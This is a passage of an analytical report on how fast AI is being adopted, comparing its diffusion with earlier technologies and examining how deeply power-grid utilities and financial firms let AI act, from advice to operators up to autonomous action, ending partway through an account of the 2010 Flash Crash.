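Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, compared the spread of generative AI with that of three older technologies, counting years from each one's "first usable product." They found that 39 to 45 percent of adults used generative AI in its fifth and sixth years. Home internet access reached that level in year five, home computers in year 22 and electric service in year 26. The result depends on that choice of year one.

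They date AI from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released for research in February 2019 and that few people outside the field ever used. They date electricity from the 1896 transmission line from Niagara, although the Pearl Street station in New York began selling power 14 years earlier. These choices make AI's spread look slower and electricity's look faster. Bick and colleagues instead date AI from ChatGPT and computers from the IBM PC of 1981.

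| Technology | Year it reached about 40% | Age, by Esposito and Zhang's start | Age, by another start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, adults | 2024 | 5 (GPT-2, 2019) | 2 (ChatGPT, 2022) |
| Internet, homes | 2000 | 5 (commercial opening, 1995) | No other start in use |
| Computers, homes | 1999 | 22 (first mass-market PCs, 1977) | 18 (IBM PC, 1981) |
| Electricity, homes | 1922 | 26 (Niagara line, 1896) | 40 (Pearl Street, 1882) |

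AI has spread at least as fast as the internet by either measure, and far faster than computers or electricity. But this compares people who use a service, often for free, with homes that had to buy equipment or pay for wiring.

Diffusion time depends only on how fast the log odds of adoption rise, so it doesn't matter which year counts as year one. The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 45 percent of adults used generative AI in late 2024, revised from 39.6 percent in the working paper. Use rose to 60.8 percent by August 2026, which implies a diffusion time of about 12 years if everyone eventually adopts. Internet use rose from about 20 percent of people in its second year to 60 percent in its seventh, which also implies about 12 years. Generative AI therefore gained its lead over the internet at the very beginning and has spread at about the same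 speed since.

The evidence from workplaces is less clear. The share of workers using computers rose from 25 percent in 1984 to 46 percent in 1993, a diffusion time of about 42 years. The share using generative AI rose from 33 percent in mid-2024 to 45.2 percent in May 2026, which gives about 16 years. But by August 2026 it had fallen to 40.5 percent, and using that figure instead raises the estimate to about 28 years.

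Firms have adopted AI faster than workers have, though from a lower base. The share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 10 percent in October 2025 under the old Census question, and from 17 percent in November 2025 to 24 percent in October 2026 under the new one. Both increases imply a diffusion time of about nine years, so the new wording raised the reported share but hardly changed the estimated speed. All these times would be shorter if adoption had a ceiling below 100 percent. But diffusion may take longer than estimated, because growth often slows, as it did for electric motors once they supplied about a quarter of factory power.

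### How little breadth says about depth

Generative AI use took up 5.3 percent of American work hours in August 2026, according to the tracker, and saved 2.1 percent of them. If 40.5 percent of workers account for all of that use, the average user spends about 13 percent of working time with it, or five hours in a 40-hour week. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over three years.

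*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports a similar result from a Census Bureau survey. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7 percent of firms answered that AI had not changed their employment in the previous six months. This is weaker evidence of shallow use than it looks, because only about 18 percent of firms used AI at all. If every firm that reported a change was a user, about a quarter of users saw one. The answers are also noisy, since two years earlier 5.4 percent of firms reported that AI had changed their employment when only about 5 percent were using it.

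Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which of their occupation's ten main tasks they did and which of those they used generative AI for. They call its use "widespread but shallow" because workers use it in many occupations, but for most tasks fewer than half of the people who do the task use AI for it. Use is lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve manual work or direct contact with people or equipment. Some of this work involves care or safety, where the researchers suggest that liability may be limiting AI use.

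Records of what people type into AI systems give more detail on how much they delegate. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), the September 2025 edition of Anthropic's regular study of how people use its model Claude, found that the share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27 to 39 percent in about eight months. Among businesses that connected Claude to their own software, 77 percent of uses followed an automated pattern. Much of the shift toward deeper use was in coding and office work, and the data cover only one company's customers. Chat records are also a poor basis for classifying work. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with the records of three AI companies and found that no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. One reason is that a record seldom shows the user's job. More than 15 percent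 of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing documents, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4 percent of workers.

None of these figures shows how deeply AI has entered the running of power grids, banks or armed forces.

### The argument that organizations set the pace

Forecasters disagree about AI partly because they are predicting different things. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish what AI can do, how widely organizations deploy it and how far it transforms society. But they add that people in the same organization looking at the same data still reach very different conclusions, and they list the speed of diffusion as one of the main points in dispute.

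Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the best-known case that AI will spread slowly. They accept that AI's abilities may improve quickly, but argue that its effects depend on how fast people, companies and institutions can change. They expect the slowest change where mistakes can kill or ruin people and organizations need long experience with a system before they can trust it. They also object to comparing AI's adoption with the personal computer's by counting users, because most people used AI for only a small part of their work and did not have to buy a machine.

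Later in 2025 they published a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progresses extremely fast. Both sides agreed that if companies soon built and deployed a much more general and capable kind of AI, it would not be a normal technology. So they disagree partly about when such AI will arrive, which adoption data can't settle.

AT&T's slow replacement of its operators supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of reorganization, and so do the payroll data for 2026. In Esposito and Zhang's model of the economy, a sudden 50 percent gain in AI efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by about 4.6 percent. Payrolls through the first quarter of 2026 show no drop near that size, either overall or in the industries most exposed to language models. If the same gain arrives over seven years, hours in the model fall by only about 0.2 percent, too little to detect in the data.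 The data therefore count against a sudden gain of that size, but Esposito and Zhang point out that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

The argument is weaker where new organizations can replace old ones. A new company has no old procedures to change, just as a new factory could be laid out around electric motors from the start. Two studies that Esposito and Zhang cite found that the number of new firms rose 10 to 20 percent more in industries where AI helps most with starting a business. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at younger firms. A new payments company or drone maker could replace an old one, but a rival power grid hardly could.

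### The argument for rapid diffusion

Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive work to being able to do all of it. He counted AI as able to do a task only if an organization could profitably hand the task over after at most a year of reorganizing. His estimate describes what AI could do, and it assumes the year of reorganizing, which would not have been enough for AT&T in 1920. People who expect fast diffusion give three reasons why organizations might adopt AI faster: the networks it needs already exist, it is getting cheaper very quickly, and it can help to install itself.

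Appel and colleagues attribute AI's fast early spread partly to existing infrastructure and to people being able to use it by typing or speaking. The survey data support this explanation for simple uses. For more complex uses, Appel and colleagues found that companies need to give the AI the right information about their business, which can require costly work on their data and organization. For example, a bank can offer a chatbot with only an internet connection, but to approve loans with AI, it needs its records in a form the AI can read.

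The price of AI is falling much faster than prices did in any of the older cases. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has been falling about 13-fold a year. In the model where a falling price alone produces an S-curve, that rate gives a diffusion time of under two years, even if buyers are only moderately willing to switch (σ = 1). The actual diffusion time among firms is about nine years. To match that, σ would have to be about 0.2, so that a 1 percent fall in price raises the ratio of new to old purchases by 0.2 percent. The comparison is rough, since the model concerns quantities bought and the Census Bureau counts firms, but it suggests that most firms are not waiting for a lower price. Appel and colleagues also found little sensitivity to price. The tasks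 that businesses gave Claude most often tended to be the more expensive ones.

Cheaper models also save little where testing and integration make up most of the cost, as in a control room. They matter more where a model would be used very many times. At a hundredth of a cent per use, a bank could have a model read every transaction rather than a sample, and a utility could have one check every sensor reading. That would raise the final level of adoption as well as its speed.

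The third reason is the most important because it concerns what slowed factories and telephone companies. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that AI might speed up its own spread by working out how to use the new technology, as skilled workers did in the past. Much of the cost of installing AI is programming, cleaning up data, writing procedures and testing, and AI can already do a good deal of that work. It could also redesign many connected tasks at once, which AT&T found so hard.

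AI can shorten the work but not all of the waiting. A utility that wants to see how a program handles two storm seasons will wait two years, however quickly AI wrote the program. Simulated storms could replace some of that experience if the utility and its regulator trust the simulation. Licenses, labor agreements and decisions about who is liable for an error also depend on people who may not act quickly. The argument is therefore strong for software companies and back offices, and weakest for the high-consequence uses where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays.

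Some evidence suggests that AI is changing a few occupations quickly. Esposito and Zhang cite a study that found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly where AI automates work. A tracker from the data company Revelio Labs put the gap at 20 percent in August 2026. However, Danish researchers found no effect on workers' earnings or hours two years after adoption, and ruled out effects larger than 2 percent.

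### Stalls and boom-bust cycles

Both sides assume that adoption will keep growing. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, argue that it could collapse, as it did in earlier "AI winters," when interest and funding dried up. In their model, each technology follows a logistic curve, but its ceiling rises as related technologies grow. Investment in a product increases when supply meets strong demand. This brings more supply, which uses up the demand, and investment falls again. When the technologies are linked and investment is too high, or growth spreads too easily from one to another, the result is irregular booms and crashes.

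The model shows how a bust could happen, but not whether one is likely. Roman and Bertolotti simulated ten identical technologies and did not estimate how close AI is to the threshold. They compared the crashes with trading in NFTs, digital tokens that people bought mostly in the hope of reselling them for more. Few businesses needed NFTs to operate. Private investment in AI in the United States rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, according to Esposito and Zhang.

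The tracker's own figures fell between May and August 2026. The May readings, reported in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026), were 45.2 percent of workers and 6.3 percent of work hours. A typical wave includes around 3,500 employed people, so chance alone would rarely produce a drop of almost five points. The drop may still come from a change in who answered, and one reading does not establish a trend. In September 2025 a widely shared chart of the Census data seemed to show large firms giving up AI, but under the broader question the share of large firms using AI rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October.

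If a bust comes, it will probably reduce some uses of AI more than others. Families in the Depression gave up telephones more readily than electricity. Similarly, companies would cancel chatbot subscriptions that save little time long before they removed AI from a system they could no longer run without it.

### What would tell the views apart

Both sides expect the number of users to be high, so it can't settle the dispute. The share of work hours that involve AI is a better measure. The table starts from 5.3 percent in August 2026 and assumes, generously, that AI could eventually take part in all work.

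| Diffusion time | Share of hours, August 2028 | Share of hours, August 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years (rapid diffusion) | 24% | 82% |
| 12 years (as for internet users) | 10% | 26% |
| 30 years (as for factory motors) | 7% | 10% |

Two years should be enough to show whether diffusion is very rapid. Distinguishing a 12-year diffusion from a 30-year one will take longer, since the survey's estimate of hours moved by a point between May and August 2026.

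Hours of use are a poor measure for critical systems, because a program that acts alone may take up no one's working time. The most useful number would be how long each installation takes, from the decision to buy until the system acts without prior approval. Adoption surveys do not record this. If AI can install itself, that time should shrink with each generation of models. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own. That would show that AI can do the technical part of an installation. If utilities and banks then still needed as many years as before to put such systems into operation, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about what sets the pace.

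## AI in electric power grids

No survey records how long a utility takes to let AI act on the grid without approval. An estimate has to start by looking at each job in running a grid separately, because some jobs leave months for a person to check what a machine proposes and others leave no time.

### How operators run a grid

Grids store little of the electricity they carry, so power plants have to produce almost exactly as much as customers are using at every moment. The frequency of the current, normally 60 cycles a second in North America, shows whether supply matches demand. If demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, automatic switches disconnect whole neighborhoods to keep the rest of the grid running.

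ERCOT keeps this balance for more than 27 million customers and about 1,250 generating units. Years ahead, planners simulate how the network would handle new plants, lines and large customers. From a week to a few hours ahead, forecasters estimate demand and the output of wind and solar farms, and operators schedule plants to match. On the day, a program recalculates every five minutes how much each plant should produce, and a control system adjusts some plants every few seconds to hold the frequency steady. Protective relays cut off a damaged line within a fraction of a second.

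| Job | Time available | What does the work now | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Months to years | Engineers with simulation programs | Early, mainly in studies of new connections |
| Maintenance | Days to years | Crews following inspections and schedules | Common, to rank equipment and trees by risk |
| Forecasting | Five minutes to a week | Statistical and weather models | Common |
| Scheduling plants | Hours to a day | Optimization programs under operators' supervision | Mostly through the forecasts |
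| Balancing | Seconds | Control systems with fixed formulas | Little |
| Protection | Fractions of a second | Relays with fixed settings | Little |

Operators have time to approve a maintenance plan or the next day's schedule, but a relay must act before anyone could approve its decision. AI used for balancing and protection would therefore have to move from giving advice to acting alone, without a stage in which an operator confirms each action.

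### Where AI is in use

Demand forecasting is the oldest use. American and Canadian utilities were already forecasting demand in the 1990s with neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. ERCOT has since built two tools. One predicts how much energy the batteries on its grid will hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers who can cut their use at short notice. Both update every hour and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. Staff read the results on a web page, so these tools count as advice to operators, the second of the four levels.

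ERCOT is also developing an AI tool to check its older automation. Wrong input data can distort the prices produced by the five-minute program, and the existing rule-based check could miss some errors for more than six months. In early results, the new tool traced the causes faster.

Utilities also use AI to decide which equipment to inspect and which trees to cut. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyze drone data on vegetation, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Deloitte estimates that vegetation management costs American investor-owned utilities, which serve most customers, about $10 billion a year, so a 5 percent saving would be worth $500 million a year. A mistake could lead to an outage or a fire, but a utility can keep up its old patrols until it knows how reliable the AI is.

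In planning, much of the interest in AI is in interconnection studies, which check whether a new power plant or data center would overload the network. Larson reports that the Energy Department's Genesis Mission funds AI tools to speed up these studies. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working together on machine learning. National Grid has already deployed a system called GridCARE in New York to free up connection capacity for large customers. Engineers have months to check the results of such tools, although a mistake might not show until the new plant or data center is running.

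Operator assistants, which answer plain-English questions about the state of the grid, are newer. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, from the grid-software company OATI, gives the example of an operator who asks which outages affect "COI". A general chatbot might interpret this as a certificate of insurance, while a program built for grids interprets it correctly as the California-Oregon Intertie, a major transmission link. ERCOT thinks assistants could eventually recommend emergency measures such as cutting power to some customers. It also warns that language models handle physical principles poorly, which limits their reliability in critical work.

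An assistant would be at the third level, action after human approval, if an operator could carry out its recommendation with one click. There is little public evidence of such uses in control rooms, and not much more of uses at the fourth level. *Market Insight*, from the research firm Verdantix, finds that adoption is accelerating in forecasting, equipment monitoring and planning but remains limited in real-time control without an operator.

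Two uses outside the operator's direct control already come close to the fourth level. The five-minute program uses short-term forecasts that nobody approves individually, some of which may come from learned models. Battery owners use software such as Tesla's Autobidder, which forecasts prices and automatically offers a battery's power for sale. In both cases, the five-minute program still checks that the result will not overload a line, and spare plants are ready to cover errors.

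### What the surveys count

The most detailed recent survey is Deloitte's, from April 2026, of executives at 60 investor-owned utilities. T&D World's *Deloitte* gives the results. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* shows utilities' use of AI by task. S&P Global asked energy and utility companies whether each type of AI was "fully integrated" across the organization. Energy Central's *Here's how North American utilities are using AI* summarizes a 2025 survey by Itron, which sells smart meters and grid software.

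| Survey | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Piloting or deploying traditional AI | 100% |
| Deloitte | Piloting or deploying generative AI | 68% |
| Deloitte | Piloting or deploying agentic AI | 38% |
| L.E.K. Consulting | Using AI to forecast demand | 62% |
| L.E.K. Consulting | Using predictive maintenance and equipment monitoring | 53% |
| L.E.K. Consulting | Using AI in customer service | 48% |
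| S&P Global | Generative AI "fully integrated" | 35% |
| S&P Global | Agentic AI "fully integrated" | 27% |
| Itron | "Fully integrated" AI, analytics and grid edge intelligence | 41% |

L.E.K. Consulting's figures are the most useful for the grid because they are broken down by task. They suggest that more than half of utilities use AI for forecasting and for maintenance. They do not show whether a person reads the forecast or a program acts on it.

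In the S&P Global survey, only 23 percent of companies had fully integrated pattern recognition, fewer than had fully integrated generative AI, although utilities have used pattern recognition far longer. Respondents probably judged integration by how many departments use a tool. A chatbot can reach every department in a few months, while a demand forecast matters to only a few of them. The 27 percent figure for agentic AI is therefore poor evidence that agents are running grids.

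In Itron's survey, the share rose from 25 to 41 percent in a year, which implies a diffusion time of six years. But Itron combined three things in one question, and it sells some of them. Deloitte's survey suggests that utilities have made less progress. Only 10 percent of them rated themselves highly developed in both AI and geospatial tools, which combine maps, satellite images and weather data, and 3 percent had fully integrated their planning for storms and other hazards across the business.

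### Smart meters as a precedent

American utilities have recently installed smart meters in most homes, under the same state regulators who will decide whether customers pay for AI. A smart meter records a customer's electricity use at least every hour and sends the readings to the utility, which no longer has to send someone to read the meter. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, found that 4.7 percent of American meters were smart meters in 2008. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, put the share at 47 percent in 2016 and 72 percent in 2022.

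The log odds of smart meter adoption rose from −3.01 in 2008 to 0.94 in 2022, or by 0.28 a year. At that rate, the diffusion time, meaning the time to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption, is about 16 years. Adoption slowed sharply over the period, with a diffusion time of 12 years at the 2008 to 2016 rate and 25 years at the 2016 to 2022 rate. Extending the earlier trend would have given 89 percent adoption in 2022, 17 points too high. If the later rate continues, the rise from 10 to 90 percent will take about 19 years, from about 2010 to 2029.

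Some of the early speed came from the 2009 economic stimulus law, which helped pay for about 16 million smart meters. Marchetti and Nakicenovic warned against extending a curve from this kind of subsidized start. Utilities that still had old meters in 2016 may also have had the least to gain from replacing them.

The spread of smart meters is a reasonable guide to how fast utilities may adopt AI that advises operators, since the buyers, regulators and long procurement process are much the same. AI office software will probably spread faster, because a crew had to visit every building to install smart meters. AI that controls equipment will probably spread more slowly, because a faulty control program can cause a blackout, while a faulty meter produces a wrong bill. The share of meters that are smart counts only installation, so a utility that uses them only for billing counts the same as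 one that uses them to locate outages.

### Reliability standards and certified operators

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, which became binding on utilities after the 2003 blackout. The standards require the people who run major control rooms in real time to hold a NERC certificate, and give them the authority and the duty to act when the grid is in danger. The standards do not ban AI, but an operator who has to answer for the outcome has good reason to ignore advice that nobody can explain. ERCOT says the difficulty of explaining AI's results is one reason adoption has been slow.

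NERC's cybersecurity standards slow adoption more directly. ERCOT reports that the standards limit its use of cloud computing, where other industries do much of their machine learning, and that NERC may have to revise its definitions before critical systems can run in the cloud. A utility could buy its own supercomputers instead, but ERCOT is concerned about the cost. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) ranks cybersecurity as the biggest obstacle to adoption, though Cisco sells security products.

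The grid's cybersecurity standards can take a long time to catch up with ordinary computing. In a rule published in March 2026, FERC approved 11 revised standards so that utilities could adopt virtualization, which lets one physical computer do the work of several (Federal Register, 2026). Companies in other industries had used it widely since the 2000s. A similar delay for cloud-based AI would last into the 2040s, although the revised standards may make the next change easier.

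AI models that keep changing are a further difficulty, because utilities have to authorize and document changes to software on their most important systems. A model that retrained every night would give them a new version to process every day. *AI in the Control Room*, from the safety-training company HSI, notes that NERC did not write its current cybersecurity standards with such models in mind. ERCOT says that its models need continuous tuning because the grid itself is changing, sometimes very fast. Utilities can freeze a model and update it a few times a year, but its forecasts will be worse between updates.

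A column in the trade publication RTO Insider warns against adding random behavior to systems designed to do the same thing every time. This objection is weak for forecasting, since forecasts have always been wrong to some degree. It is stronger for control, but operators already run the high-voltage grid to survive the sudden loss of any one line or plant, so one wrong command to a breaker should not cause a blackout. The greater danger is a program that makes the same mistake at many substations at once, which can happen if many utilities buy the same model.

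NERC's standards mostly cover only the high-voltage grid. States regulate the local lines that carry power to homes, and a mistake on those lines affects a few thousand customers rather than a region. AI that acts without human approval will probably appear there first.

### Outputs that nobody can audit

An expert told Wilden in October 2026 that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system did, but this was a personal judgment that no survey has tested. Regulators have similar concerns. In an order that the press called an audit of utilities' AI use, the New York commission listed hallucinations (confident but false outputs), misconfiguration and cyberattacks among its worries. Each utility must submit a complete inventory of its AI uses, along with its policies and procedures, and the commission will compare these with accepted frameworks for governing AI.

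The inventories will probably be long, because the commission's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. Some forecasting models that utilities have run for decades would qualify. Because the definition covers predictions and decisions alike, a bare list would show how widely utilities use AI but reveal little about how much control they give it, unless they also recorded who approves each action.

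*AI Reg Lab February 2026* (2026), from the British energy regulator Ofgem, treats auditability as a requirement for daily work. Engineers need to know how a system reached its result, and how uncertain that result is, well enough to use it safely.

Recording what an AI system did is easier than explaining why. The utility has to save the model's input data, exact version and output, along with the operator's response. Engineers can build this into a new system fairly cheaply, but it is harder to add to one the utility has already bought. Explanation is a research problem. ERCOT describes methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, which might show an engineer that a forecast depended on a broken thermometer. These methods cannot show that the model will behave well in a storm unlike any in its training data.

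A new NERC standard for monitoring networks, CIP-015-1, has a deadline in October 2028. According to an opinion piece in Utility Dive, choices made in 2026 will determine which utilities are ready, because buying, installing and testing a system takes so long. Its advice to utilities that plan to use AI for this monitoring is to ask vendors now whether they can produce a full audit trail for any decision in the past three years. The dates suggest that one installation takes about two years, for AI that only monitors.

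### Old equipment and cost recovery

Many of the control platforms that run grids are decades old, according to *Harnessing AI's Potential*, by the technology vendor WWT. Forecasting software can easily work alongside them because it needs only a copy of the data. Software that sends commands has to connect to the old platform and, through it, to breakers that may have no remote control. If utilities replace those breakers only when they wear out, remote control will take decades to spread.

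Regulators also decide which costs a utility may pass on to customers. WWT notes that utilities earn their returns on capital spending that state commissions have approved, which discourages large investments in unproven technology. A utility that spends $100 million on transformers earns a profit on them for decades. If it spends the same amount on a software subscription, it normally recovers only the cost. AI that made a new power line unnecessary could reduce the utility's profit.

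Like AT&T's automatic switches, smart meters were capital, and they cut the cost of reading meters as soon as utilities installed them. Some states now let utilities treat certain cloud software as capital, which would remove part of the obstacle for AI. ERCOT, which owns no power lines and earns no profit, has other problems. It describes much of its data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access, and few of its staff are trained to build machine-learning tools.

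### How fast each level might spread

The table gives a range for the diffusion time at each level and the resulting dates, counting from 2026 and assuming that every large American utility eventually adopts. The first two shares come from the Deloitte and L.E.K. Consulting surveys. The last two are guesses because nobody has measured them.

| Depth of integration | Share of large utilities in 2026 | Diffusion time | Result |
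|---|---|---|---|
| Office aid | 68% (generative AI, including pilots) | 6–12 years | 90% in 2028–2030 |
| Advice to operators | 62% (demand forecasting) | 12–25 years | 90% in 2031–2036 |
| Action after human approval | 3% (assumed) | 12–25 years | 50% in 2035–2046 |
| Action without prior approval | 1% (assumed) | 15–40 years | 10% in 2034–2048 |

For office aid, the short end of the range is based on the pace in Itron's survey, and the long end on the pace at which American adults have taken up generative AI. The ranges for advice and for action after approval are based on the fastest and slowest periods of smart-meter installation. They assume that approved actions will reach control rooms through ordinary software upgrades, without new equipment in the field. If the true share for action after approval is 1.5 percent rather than 3, the dates for that level are two to four years later.

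The widest range is for AI that acts without prior approval. The short end assumes that utilities begin with batteries and local lines, where remote control already exists. It also assumes that regulators accept evidence from simulations and from trial runs in which the software records what it would have done without sending commands. AI that writes and tests most of its own connections to the old platforms would also speed adoption. The long end assumes that utilities wait for equipment to wear out and for standards to change. For the high-voltage grid, the saturation level could be zero if NERC or FERC reserves decisions there for certified operators.

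All the dates assume that no major blackout is traced to AI. Such a blackout could stop deeper use of AI for years while leaving its use in forecasting almost untouched. The dates also leave out most of the nearly 3,000 American utilities, which are small and often belong to towns or to their customers. Many of these buy their power, and often their software, through a larger organization, so they may get AI forecasts early without deciding to. They would be among the last to let AI operate their own breakers, as small telephone exchanges were among the last to automate.

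## AI in finance

Banks own little equipment that has to wear out before it is replaced, so they avoid most of the delay that utilities face in waiting for new breakers and sensors. For decades, they have also let software make some decisions on its own. In 1992 the American company HNC Software began selling Falcon, a neural network that scores card payments for signs of fraud. When a bank's software declines a card because of such a score, it is working at the deepest level of integration. AI in finance reached that level more than thirty years ago, though only for small decisions.

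### How deep the main uses go

Financial firms very commonly use AI to help with office tasks such as document work. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, covers 352 financial firms as well as AI vendors and regulators. Four of the five most common uses it lists are in the back office. The most common is process automation, which 79 percent of firms are at least piloting.

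Fraud detection (57 percent) and credit risk modeling (54 percent) are less common uses of AI, but they are often more deeply integrated. A shop needs an answer on a card payment within seconds, so software decides alone. Money laundering checks allow more time, so the software usually raises an alert for an investigator to examine.

Many lenders let software approve or refuse credit cards and small loans, while a loan officer decides on large business loans after reading a credit score. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, an officer who always follows the score adds little human judgment.

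In trading, programs with fixed rules have long quoted prices and split large orders into small ones without anyone approving each trade. Letting AI choose what to buy goes further, and JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow it, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the Financial Times.

Payments by AI agents are the newest use. A customer might ask an agent to find a flight and pay for it. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that some financial institutions have restricted outside programs' access to customer accounts. In consumer research by the British regulator, the FCA, 16 percent of people used AI for their personal finances, mostly to explain or compare things, and only 13 percent were willing to give it real-time access to their banking data.

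### What supervisors have counted

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers and markets, run the most useful survey. The latest edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), came out on October 26. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions about AI agents.

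| What the regulators counted | Firms asked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses any AI | 196 | 86% |
| Has agents that support human decisions | 105 | 80% |
| Has agents that act within predefined rules | 105 | 46% |
| Has agents that need human approval for certain actions | 105 | 22% |
| Has agents with broad autonomy | 105 | 2% |
| Has or plans agents that trade, start payments or approve customer outcomes | 105 | At most 9% |

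The share of firms using AI was 58 percent in 2022 and 75 percent in 2024. The rise to 86 percent implies a diffusion time of about 12 years, but the regulators caution that the firms and questions changed between editions of the survey. Participation was also voluntary (Burges Salmon, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026), and firms with something to report may have been more willing to answer.

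These shares of firms measure only how widely firms have adopted AI. The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also counted individual uses of AI. Three-quarters of firms used AI. Of their AI uses, 55 percent involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent involved fully autonomous decisions.

The 2 percent of firms whose agents have broad autonomy amounts to about two firms. Some of the 46 percent whose agents act within predefined rules probably also let them take minor actions without prior approval, since an agent working within such rules may not need approval for each action. The questions were about agents, so a bank whose fraud model declines thousands of cards a day could still report no autonomous agents.

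UK financial firms seem to be adding AI systems faster than they are putting AI to highly important uses. About 7 percent of the AI systems they reported in 2026 were highly important to their business, down from 16 percent in 2024, although the number of highly important systems rose (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Ten firms accounted for 43 percent of all the systems.

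Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, but European Central Bank (ECB) president Christine Lagarde described most current uses as having limited autonomy, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). In the Cambridge survey, 52 percent of firms were adopting agentic AI, and more than half of those were still running pilots.

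Global data are more limited. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators internationally. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests indicators that national authorities could track. According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the FSB found that these authorities were at an "early stage" in tracking the risks and had large gaps in their data.

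### From trading floors to electronic markets

Finance has already automated one large job, matching buyers with sellers, which traders used to do in person on exchange floors. The Toronto Stock Exchange began matching some orders by computer in 1977, but most trading in stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange still took place on that exchange's floor for almost thirty more years.

The New York exchange then lost that trading quickly. In a January 2010 review, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, put the exchange's share of trading in its listed stocks at 79.1 percent in January 2005 and 25.1 percent in October 2009. The rest of the trading, which rose from 20.9 to 74.9 percent, went to rivals that matched orders almost entirely by computer. The log odds of their share went from −1.33 to 1.09 in 4.75 years, which gives a diffusion time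 of 8.6 years. Automation probably spread faster than that, because this count treats all trading on the New York exchange as manual, even though the exchange began offering fully automated trading in October 2006.

Trading in German government bond futures went electronic even faster. In 1996, London's trading floor still handled about two-thirds of it. By the end of 1998, an all-electronic exchange in Frankfurt had almost the whole market.

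Several things made the shift to electronic trading quicker than building a railroad or replacing electricity meters. Brokers already had computers and telephone lines, and they could send one order to a new exchange without giving up the old one. Traders also want to be where other traders are, so once an electronic market had enough orders, other traders followed. New exchanges had no trading floor to close, much as new factories could start out with electric motors. In 2005, the SEC adopted a rule that protected an exchange's price quotes only if traders could reach them automatically, which put slow floors at a disadvantage.

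High-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within seconds or less, shows that automation can stop spreading before it takes over a market. The consulting firm Tabb Group estimated its share of American stock trading at 21 percent in 2005 and 61 percent in 2009. A logistic curve through those two figures, with a ceiling of 100 percent, gives 85 percent in 2012, but the actual share had fallen to about half.

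The nine-year diffusion time is a fair guide to how fast financial firms can hand over a task once a reliable system exists and rivals are using it, but it leaves out the decades of slow growth before 2005. Matching orders is also much easier to check than a loan decision by a learned model, because anyone with the records can see whether the best price came first.

### The Flash Crash of May 2010

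On May 6, 2010, American stock prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, published their reconstruction on September 30:

1. Worries about European debt had already pushed prices down, and there were fewer buyers than usual.
2. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
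3. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them on, largely to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.
4. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.
5. At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange's own safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover.
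6. Many firms' systems had meanwhile stopped trading in individual stocks because the prices looked wrong. With few real offers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later canceled them.

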